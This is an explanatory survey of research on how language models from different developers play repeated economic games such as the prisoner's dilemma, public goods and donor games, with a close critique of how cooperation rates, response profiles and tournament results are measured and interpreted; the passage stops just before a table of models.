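# Consistent Strategic Tendencies in Language Models and Where They Come From

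## What a strategic tendency is and how games reveal it

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Companies now use such models as agents that negotiate, buy and compete on someone's behalf, where the outcome of a choice depends partly on what another party chooses. A *strategic tendency* is a consistent pattern in how a model makes such choices. Researchers look for these patterns by having models play simple games with fixed payoffs, mostly from experimental economics, and counting how often they make each choice.

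Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano received the same prompt, which described round seven of ten against a player who had cooperated four times and then defected twice. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated and in its reply cited the long-run benefit to both players. GPT-5 Nano defected and cited the opponent's defections.

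One pair of answers is not enough to establish a tendency. Claude's answer was unusual for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its opponents' defections across all the cooperation games in Affonso's data. The two models do differ, though, and the difference is clearest in opening moves, when there is no history to react to. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every opening round, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4 per cent of them.

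### The prisoner's dilemma

In the version that Affonso used, each pair of choices pays the following points, with the model's own payoff first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Because defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, game theorists call it the *dominant* action. But two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

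Other studies keep the order of the payoffs but change the numbers, which matters when comparing their results. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gains 2 points against a cooperator and saves 1 against a defector. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 5. Defecting still gains 2 points against a cooperator but saves 5 against a defector, so caution alone is a much better reason to defect in that game.

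People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a single round, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Recent models can look far more selfish. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five of six models defected almost every time across four single-round dilemmas. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers had instructed every model to maximise its own points, and defection is the correct way to do that in a single round, so the games left little room for a tendency to appear.

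### Repeated play and the last round

Most experiments therefore repeat the game against the same opponent. Akata and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, set out a procedure that later studies have adopted. In each of ten rounds, they described the payoffs to the model in plain sentences, listed both players' choices from all earlier rounds, and asked which option it chose. They labeled the options J and F so that a word like "defect" could not sway the answer. The model itself does not change during the game, so it can learn about its opponent only from the prompt.

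If both players know that such a game has ten rounds and care only about points, theory predicts that they will defect in every round. In round ten, defecting can't affect any later rounds, so both defect. They can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then can change the last round, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, extends to round one. According to Affonso's summary of experiments on finitely repeated games, however, people cooperate for much of the game, and 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the final round.

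An uncertain end changes the calculation. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, and that the opponent plays *grim trigger*, a rule that cooperates until the other side defects once and defects for ever after. A model that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, which adds up to an expected 3/(1 − δ). A model that defects from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point a round from then on, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation does at least as well when

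3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the same payoffs and gave each match a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Ignoring the paper's 30-round cap, cooperating against grim trigger scores higher than defecting at the two higher values of δ and lower at the lowest.

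Even a high δ does not make cooperation the only rational course. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if the game is likely enough to continue, players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to mutual defection. They also note that permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The payoffs do not determine which course a model takes, so its choice reveals something about the model.

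### Three other games

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each player keeps a sum or pays it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. In the three-player version by Tewolde and colleagues, the multiplier is 1.5, so each unit paid in returns half a unit to every player. The contributor therefore loses half a unit, even though the group as a whole gains.

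In the *trust game*, an investor sends some tokens to a trustee, the experimenter triples them, and the trustee decides how many to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so an investor who expects this sends nothing. But human investors typically send about half.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept even one token out of 100, but people usually offer 40 to 50.

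### Cooperation rate and response profile

The most common measure is the *cooperation rate*, the share of decisions in which a model cooperates. The *response profile*, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call a "strategic fingerprint", is more informative. It gives the probability that the model cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round: P(C|CC), P(C|CD), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD). The model's own previous move is written first, so P(C|CD) is the probability that it cooperates after it cooperated and its opponent defected.

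Take a match of six rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | D | D | C | C | D |

The model cooperated in four rounds out of six, so its cooperation rate is 4/6, or 67 per cent. For the profile, one looks at what followed each round:

- Rounds 1 and 5 ended CC, and the model cooperated both times afterwards, so P(C|CC) = 1.
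- Round 2 ended CD, and the model then defected, so P(C|CD) = 0.
- Round 4 ended DC, and the model then cooperated, so P(C|DC) = 1.
- Round 3 ended DD, and the model then defected, so P(C|DD) = 0.

The profile 1, 0, 1, 0 matches *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Three of the four numbers here each rest on a single observation, which is why real studies pool many matches. Even then, some cells can stay empty, since a model that never defects provides no data on P(C|DC) or P(C|DD).

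The cooperation rate alone is misleading when opponents differ. The next table shows what some simple rules would do over ten rounds against three programmed opponents. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The opponent in the last column defects in round one and cooperates after that.

| Rule | Profile (CC, CD, DC, DD) | Rate against constant cooperation | Rate against constant defection | Rate against one early defection |
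|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Tit-for-tat always follows the same rule, but its cooperation rate can range from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the opponent. Against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects, it makes the same moves as grim trigger. Their moves differ only when an opponent defects and then cooperates again, because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting.

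Akata and colleagues included such an opponent, which defected once and otherwise cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated with it in only one of ten rounds. It also cooperated in one round with a player that always defected, and in all ten with a player that always cooperated. These results match the grim trigger row. When the researchers then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

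The opponent affects newer models' behaviour just as much. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 play 20 rounds against two kinds of programmed partner. A generous partner rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionist cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking the larger share. The three models together cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionists. Researchers who used only one kind of partner would therefore have judged the same models cooperative or uncooperative depending on which kind they chose.

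Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated at similar overall rates (56.7, 54.4 and 52.3 per cent of rounds), but they differed in the last round against a generous partner. Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's stated reputation and facial expression. A last-round switch against half the partners can change the overall rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it barely shows in the averages. The response profile doesn't show it either because it pools all rounds, so the switch is clear only when cooperation is counted round by round.

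A model may also have misunderstood the game. de Melo and colleagues checked this with the *harmony game*, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only around 60 per cent of the time, while the three newer models always cooperated. Some of what looks like distrust in the older models' prisoner's dilemma play may therefore be a misunderstanding of the payoffs.

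Studies also differ in which rounds they count when measuring *forgiveness*, the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. Affonso counts every round after an opponent's defection, which combines P(C|CD) with P(C|DD). Payne and Alloui-Cros mostly use the term for P(C|CD) alone. A model that forgives a first betrayal but never escapes from mutual defection would look forgiving on their measure and much less so on Affonso's.

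### What "stable" can mean

Authors often call a model's strategic behaviour stable or persistent. They use these words for three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A strategic tendency should be stable across repeated runs. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different moves. Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, while Affonso set it to 1, which let the variation show. Measuring that variation requires repeating whole games, because each move depends on the ones before it and the rounds of one match are not independent observations. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each complete run as one observation. In that study, three models,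 each playing against copies of itself, settled into cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with no variation across ten runs of 50 rounds, so chance does not explain the result for those models in that setting.

A strategic tendency should be **stable across games and wordings**. A model might cooperate because the cooperative option came first in the list. Akata and colleagues discarded several smaller models that picked the first option more than 95 per cent of the time, whichever option it was. For GPT-4, they changed the order and letters of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added cover stories. GPT-4 mostly remained reluctant to forgive, with exceptions in two of the versions that used coins. However, it began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. That is a reason to forgive, so the change is hardly a defect in the model, but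 it shows that the tendency depended on how the opponent was described. Rewording one game can't show whether a tendency carries over to another, such as from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust game.

**Stable across model versions.** Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version may play differently even if it keeps the old name. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. de Melo and colleagues found that cooperation rose from 42.9 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent in GPT-5.2 and barely changed in Claude. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different GPT models against different opponents, and de Melo and colleagues asked only the newer models to explain every move in the main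 runs. Neither set of results supports a claim as broad as "GPT models are becoming less cooperative".

### How training could produce a tendency

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the base model on example answers so that it responds to requests in the same way.

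*Preference or reward training* usually comes next, and makes answers of a better-scoring kind more likely. The methods differ in where the score comes from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a separate model to imitate human judgements and uses it to score answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The *training pipeline* is the whole sequence of data and stages, and a *lineage* is a base model and the later versions that anyone trains from it.

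A habit of cooperating could enter at any of these points. Pretraining text includes decades of writing about tit-for-tat, example answers might be full of compromise, and judges in a later stage might reward replies that sound fair or get the arithmetic right. These are only hypotheses, and we can't tell which are right by comparing Claude with GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI each train their models with their own data and methods, so switching from Claude to GPT changes the developer, the model family and the entire pipeline at once. Statisticians call this *confounding*, where two possible causes vary together and their effects can't be separated using the data.

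Comparing successive models from one developer still leaves several possible causes for a difference in their behavior. De Melo and colleagues note that their newer models differ from the older ones in training data, RLHF procedures, size and safety tuning, as well as in the ability to reason at length before answering. Affonso describes strategic personalities as products of the training pipeline, which goes further than the evidence. The suggestion that Anthropic's method makes its models unusually consistent is plausible, but, as Affonso acknowledges, observational data cannot identify the causal mechanism.

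Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because one organisation can continue training a model that another began. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies seven lineages, three of which pass to a different organisation after pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1, Hugging Face trained Zephyr from a Mistral model, and Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade from Alibaba's Qwen3. Researchers can test these models before and after the handover. Statistical analysis can estimate how much of the variation between models is associated with the developer, but finding the cause requires changing one factor and holding the rest fixed, for instance by fine-tuning two base models on each other's instruction data. Outsiders cannot do that with Claude, GPT or Gemini while their developers keep the base models private.

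## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments between GPT, Gemini and Claude models

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest programs, won both. But a strategy's success depends on which others are present, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), a researcher's post about re-running the second tournament, warns against generalising from its results.

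An *evolutionary tournament* repeats the contest in several phases. Strategies that score well get more copies in the next phase, and strategies that score badly lose copies or disappear. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven of these tournaments with language models as some of the players. They concluded that the models had distinctive and persistent styles: Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were trusting, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. Some of the measured differences are large, but the evidence that they persist is much weaker.

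### How the tournaments worked

Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Random cooperates half the time. A Bayesian program estimates which of four simple rules its opponent is following and plays the best response to that rule.

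Each of the five phases had 276 matches, with every agent playing every other agent once. Before each move, a model received the rules, the probability that the match would end after that round, and a record of up to 20 earlier rounds against the same opponent. The model was told to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning before its move, but was not told who the opponent was.

The tournaments used models that were small even at the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash formed a "basic" pair, which played at ending probabilities of 10 and 25 per cent. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash formed an "advanced" pair, which played at 10, 25 and 75 per cent, and again at 10 per cent with a Random agent added back to the population in every phase. The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and had a 10 per cent ending probability. Its 20 agents were four copies each of Claude, GPT-4o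 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bayesian and Random. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* noted that the results might not hold for much more advanced models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4.

After each phase, the researchers calculated the number of copies of each strategy for the next one:

N′ = N × (F / F̄)²

Here N is the current number of copies, F is the strategy's average points per move, and F̄ is the average of F across all strategies still present. Squaring the ratio strengthens selection. A strategy with two copies that scores 20 per cent above the average gets 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three. The researchers then added or removed agents to keep the total constant. A new copy of GPT-4o Mini, for example, was the same model with the same prompt and no memory of earlier phases, so the models did not evolve.

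The rounding affects the results. In the 25 per cent tournament with the advanced models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe 25 per cent as a "sweet spot" for stability. But with this rounding, a strategy with two copies keeps exactly two as long as it scores between about 13 per cent below the average and 12 per cent above it. The population could therefore stay the same even if some strategies consistently did better than others.

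### Cooperation rates and survival

The table gives the share of moves in which each developer's model cooperated, pooled over all five phases.

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models, 10% ending probability | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Basic models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Advanced models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Advanced models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Advanced models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
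| Advanced models, 10%, Random put back | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three developers, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in every tournament. When matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the gap between the advanced models was only 2.4 percentage points, but it widened as matches got shorter. At 75 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than before.

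The chance of another round was then only one quarter, too low for cooperation to earn more points than defection even against grim trigger, so defecting was the right response for a model told to maximise its points. Gemini grew from two copies to four, eight and then 17, and GPT-4o Mini had disappeared by the third phase. The final population was 16 Gemini agents and 8 suspicious tit-for-tat agents. Since suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection and then copies its opponent, the agents defected against each other in nearly every round. They earned about 1 point a round, a third of what mutual cooperation would have earned them.

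Longer matches produced no such takeover. At 10 per cent, GPT-4o Mini finished with three copies and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two. When the researchers kept putting Random back, Gemini finished with three and GPT-4o Mini with two. A difference of one copy in a single tournament is too small to show which model is the better player. The Bayesian program did better than both models in both tournaments.

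Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more in the three-developer tournament than in any other. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that it worked out that its opponents were not simple programs. A more ordinary explanation is that fewer opponents defected first. This tournament left out suspicious tit-for-tat, Alternator and Prober, which all defect without provocation, and Random soon died out. When matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini continued to cooperate after about 99 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds with or without those programs, so facing fewer of them would by itself raise its overall cooperation rate.

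### Response profiles

The next table gives the response profiles of the advanced models and Claude, with each model's own previous move written first.

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 75% | 100% | 16.7% | no data | no data |
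| GPT-4o Mini, 10%, Random put back | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini, three developers | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, Random put back | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three developers | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
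| Claude 3 Haiku, three developers | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

Both models nearly always continued mutual cooperation in all but the 75 per cent tournament. They differed most after the opponent had exploited them (CD) and after they had exploited the opponent (DC). GPT-4o Mini was more likely to cooperate in both cases in every tournament with data.

The Decoder reported that Gemini forgave exploitation about 3 per cent of the time, OpenAI's models 16 to 47 per cent and Claude 63 per cent, but these figures come from different tournaments. In the one tournament that all three played, the rates were 9 per cent for Gemini, 47 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and 63 per cent for Claude. The order is the same, but GPT-4o Mini had forgiven only 15.5 per cent of the time against the classic strategies at the same ending probability. Changing its opponents moved its rate by 32 points, twice the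 gap between it and Claude.

The profile records only the last round, while the models saw up to 20. A defection after ten rounds of cooperation and a fifth defection in a row can both count as CD. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) object that the profiles are therefore cumulative statistics about play and do not reveal the rule a model follows.

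The profiles from the 75 per cent tournament contain very little information. A match there lasts 1/0.75, or about 1.3, rounds on average, so roughly three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, which have no previous round and do not enter the profile. GPT-4o Mini made 194 decisions in total, according to the paper. It defected five times after being exploited, and its rate of 16.7 per cent implies that it cooperated once, so that figure rests on six cases. (The paper also says that it never defected first. Five defections in 194 decisions would give a cooperation rate of 97.4 per cent instead of the reported 95.7, so one of these numbers must be slightly wrong.)

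### The written rationales

The tournaments produced 31,949 moves, each with a written rationale. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, label a random 10 per cent of the rationales. The labels recorded whether a rationale referred to how long the match might last and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent.

Google's and Anthropic's models agreed on 84 per cent of the labels for match length and 86.6 per cent of those for the opponent. Google's model found a hypothesis about the opponent in 73 per cent of the rationales and Anthropic's in 85.5 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 66 per cent of the opponent labels by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was lower for the opponent (0.60) than for match length (0.75). To count a rationale as containing a hypothesis about the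 opponent, Google's model required an explicit guess, such as that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, while Anthropic's accepted any reasoning that took the opponent's past moves into account.

When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash referred to match length in 146 of the 148 rationales on which the coders agreed, and GPT-4o Mini did so in 3 of 10. In one rationale, GPT-4o Mini mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still recommended cooperation because it might build trust. In a rare case where Gemini cooperated, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33.

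Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move. That is possible, since the model writes the rationale first and it can influence the text that follows. But a misreading of the ending probability could also affect the rationale and the move separately. To find out, researchers would have to change only the rationale and see whether the move changed.

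Another of the paper's arguments depends on what counts as discussing the opponent's strategy. After an opponent defected, GPT-4o Mini retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time when its rationale discussed the opponent's strategy and never when it did not. Under the broader definition, a rationale that says "they defected, so I will defect" counts as discussing the opponent, so retaliation without such a discussion would be almost impossible by definition.

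The rationales show that Gemini 2.5 Flash referred to the ending probability more often than the other model, and that its play changed more when the probability did. They can't establish why the models differed.

### Are these family traits?

The researchers ran each tournament once. Thousands of moves are enough to estimate how a model played in that tournament, but not how much the result would vary if the tournament were rerun. A chance result early on can change the population in every later phase.

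Because of selection, the models also faced different opponents. At 75 per cent, about 70 per cent of Gemini's matches took place in the last two phases, when only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat were left. GPT-4o Mini played only in the first two phases, when many opponents still opened with cooperation.

This cannot explain the main result, because a model has no information about its opponent when it chooses its opening move. Gemini cooperated in at most about 3 per cent of its opening moves, even if all its cooperative moves were opening moves, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated in at least about 94 per cent, even if all its defections were. The two models therefore responded differently to the same 75 per cent prompt.

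GPT-4o Mini and Claude ran at a temperature of 0.7, while Gemini ran at Google's default. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 94 per cent, but it could account for some of the smaller gaps in the profiles.

The evidence that the whole Gemini or GPT family shares a trait is weaker. When the match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Google's basic model cooperated 63.1 per cent of the time and its advanced model 85.2 per cent. That 22.1-point difference is about nine times the gap between the advanced Google and OpenAI models. Only the advanced models played at 75 per cent, so the most striking contrast comes from one model per developer. Claude was represented by one model in one tournament, which can't show whether a tendency persists across tournaments or Claude models.

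Later studies with other models support parts of the claim. Pal and colleagues asked five larger models for an opening move 50 times at each of several ending probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 49 times at 1 per cent, 45 times at 10 per cent, 30 times at 20 per cent and 10 times at 50 per cent. GPT-4o cooperated all 50 times at every level, and so did GPT-5 except at 50 per cent, where it cooperated 49 times. This matches the contrast between the smaller Gemini and GPT models. But GPT-5 responded to the ending probability in later rounds. After exploiting its opponent, it returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 at 1 per cent and 9 times at 50 per cent.

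Claude's reputation for forgiveness has less support. When Pal and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that the other player had just exploited it, it never cooperated in 50 attempts, and neither did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o or GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual defection and after exploiting its opponent, which fits Claude 3 Haiku's relatively high cooperation rates in those two situations. The two Claude models may therefore share some tendencies, but not the forgiveness after betrayal that the tournaments made Claude known for.

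*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* reports a contrasting result for OpenAI. The study put 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral into five-phase evolutionary tournaments with 13 classic strategies and three learning algorithms. Most of the models kept cooperating when matches were short. Only OpenAI's GPT-5-mini adjusted its play to the length of matches in a sophisticated way, a behaviour that Payne and Alloui-Cros had associated with Gemini.

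In another group of experiments, models write complete strategies in advance. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced the method, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, applied it to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. A simulation then started with four agents of each attitude and let the more successful agents replace others until only one attitude remained.

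With the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in about 2 per cent of 500 simulations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first three models, each from a different developer, were statistically indistinguishable, while the two Google models differed clearly. Zúñiga Bolívar nonetheless calls the developer the strongest correlate of the outcomes and cites the earlier tournaments as corroboration. Under some other prompts and starting populations, Gemini 2.5 Flash became the most aggressive model. Claude's results were more stable across versions, and those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost matched those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study.

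Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that the association between developer and outcome may not be causal. Each model coded its own strategies, so poor coding could look like a different strategic tendency. The 500 simulations also all drew on the same 75 strategies per model, so they measure precisely how much results vary by chance within the simulation, but they don't show what would happen if a model wrote a new set.

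Payne and Alloui-Cros chose models from rival companies to see whether different training data or fine-tuning would lead to different strategic profiles. The profiles did differ, but so did the models' architecture and, in Gemini's case, the temperature setting. The tournaments support claims about the profiles of GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, to a lesser extent, the other three models under this prompt, but they provide no way to trace the differences to a stage of training. Payne's later work on simulated nuclear crises used different models and a different game, so it does not repeat this test.

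### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier evolutionary experiment that did repeat its runs. It used the *donor game*, in which one player decides how much of a resource to give to another, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gains in the long run if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own resources while others give.

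Each run used 12 copies of one model, and each agent started with 10 units. The agents played 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving, and no two met more than once. A donor could see how much the recipient had given in its previous turn and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved, up to three steps back. Cooperation had to rely on reputation because agents couldn't repay or punish a partner directly.

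Before playing, each agent wrote a strategy. The six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved little, and GPT-4o groups became poorer.

Claude established cooperation in three of its five runs. In those three, its agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses below some initial threshold. Five runs are too few to locate one, but they show how selection can turn a small difference in opening generosity into a large difference in final wealth. They also show the risk of running a tournament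 only once, since the researchers could easily have concluded from a single run that Claude does not learn to cooperate.

In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to remove twice that amount from a recipient. Gemini 1.5 Flash used this punishment in 14.29 per cent of encounters, and its groups became much poorer. GPT-4o used it in 1.65 per cent and Claude in 0.06 per cent. Claude's groups became richer still, but Claude hardly ever punished, so the gain can't have come mainly from the punishments themselves. The threat of punishment may have influenced the strategies its agents wrote.

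Such differences may be smaller in larger populations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three group dilemmas, including the public goods game. When successful behaviour spread by imitation, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs, in all three games.

The developers also rank differently in the donor game than in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. GPT-4o came last in the donor game, behind Gemini 1.5 Flash, whereas OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. The two studies used different models and different games, and either could explain the difference. The rankings may not hold for newer models, since Affonso found that cooperation varies between model generations as well as between developers.

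## Twenty-five models from seven developers in 38 games

The prisoner's dilemma tournaments compared one or two models from each developer in a single game. In April 2026, Affonso published a broader comparison in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. The models played alike in games that reward coordination or thinking ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of how much a model cooperates. That claim is harder to defend than the finding that cooperation rates differ, partly because the most cooperative models also faced unusually cooperative opponents.

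### The games and the prompt

Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a *commons dilemma*, in which players draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. In the *diner's dilemma*, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each person to order the expensive dish. In the *El Farol bar game*, going to a bar beats staying at home only if fewer than 60 per cent of the players go.

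Another six games test coordination, and most reward players for matching each other's choices. Five test *strategic depth*, or how many steps of other players' reasoning a player can anticipate. In the *beauty contest*, for example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, one who expects the others to do that picks 22, and so on down to 0. The remaining 17 games cover fairness, trust, negotiation, risk, and contests such as auctions.

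A model's overall cooperation rate averages over ten cooperation games, but cooperation does not mean quite the same thing in all of them. In the El Farol game, neither choice is clearly the cooperative one, since the bar is no use to anyone if everybody goes or if nobody does. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 points, while mutual cooperation earns 3 each. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each per round, so constant cooperation is not the best joint plan.

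Affonso used the prompt structure of Akata and colleagues but varied the labels. Each match used one of six pairs of neutral letters, and the order of the two options changed at random each round, so a model that preferred one letter or position would not look cooperative or uncooperative.

Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this number and the number of the current round.

### Two sets of opponents

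Affonso divided the models into two groups and tested them differently. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed-strategy opponents (programs that follow a known rule). Affonso planned to repeat every combination of game and opponent five times.

Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost 10 to 30 times as much to run as the other models. They played only against the fixed strategies, once per combination, so they account for under 8 per cent of all matches. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection.

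The 16 cheaper models may not have faced the same mix of opponents either. A full set of pairings would give every model a similar number of matches, but the data include 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 1,529 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

### Similar competence, different cooperation

To compare how much models differ in each kind of game, Affonso used the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For the 25 cooperation rates, the same calculation gives about 0.5.

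Part of this contrast comes from the games. When both players gain by matching, capable models have every reason to act alike, whereas repeated dilemmas allow several defensible policies. One of the strategic-depth games seems to have a mistake in its rules. Each player requests between 11 and 20 dollars, and both get what they requested if the total is 20 or less, but the smallest possible total is 22. But a flaw in one game out of 38 does not affect the spread in cooperation, which is far too large to be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 63.8 to 79.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.0 to 1.9 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

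The next table lists the models by product line, oldest first. It leaves out the versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before answering, whose rates were within two points of the standard versions' rates.

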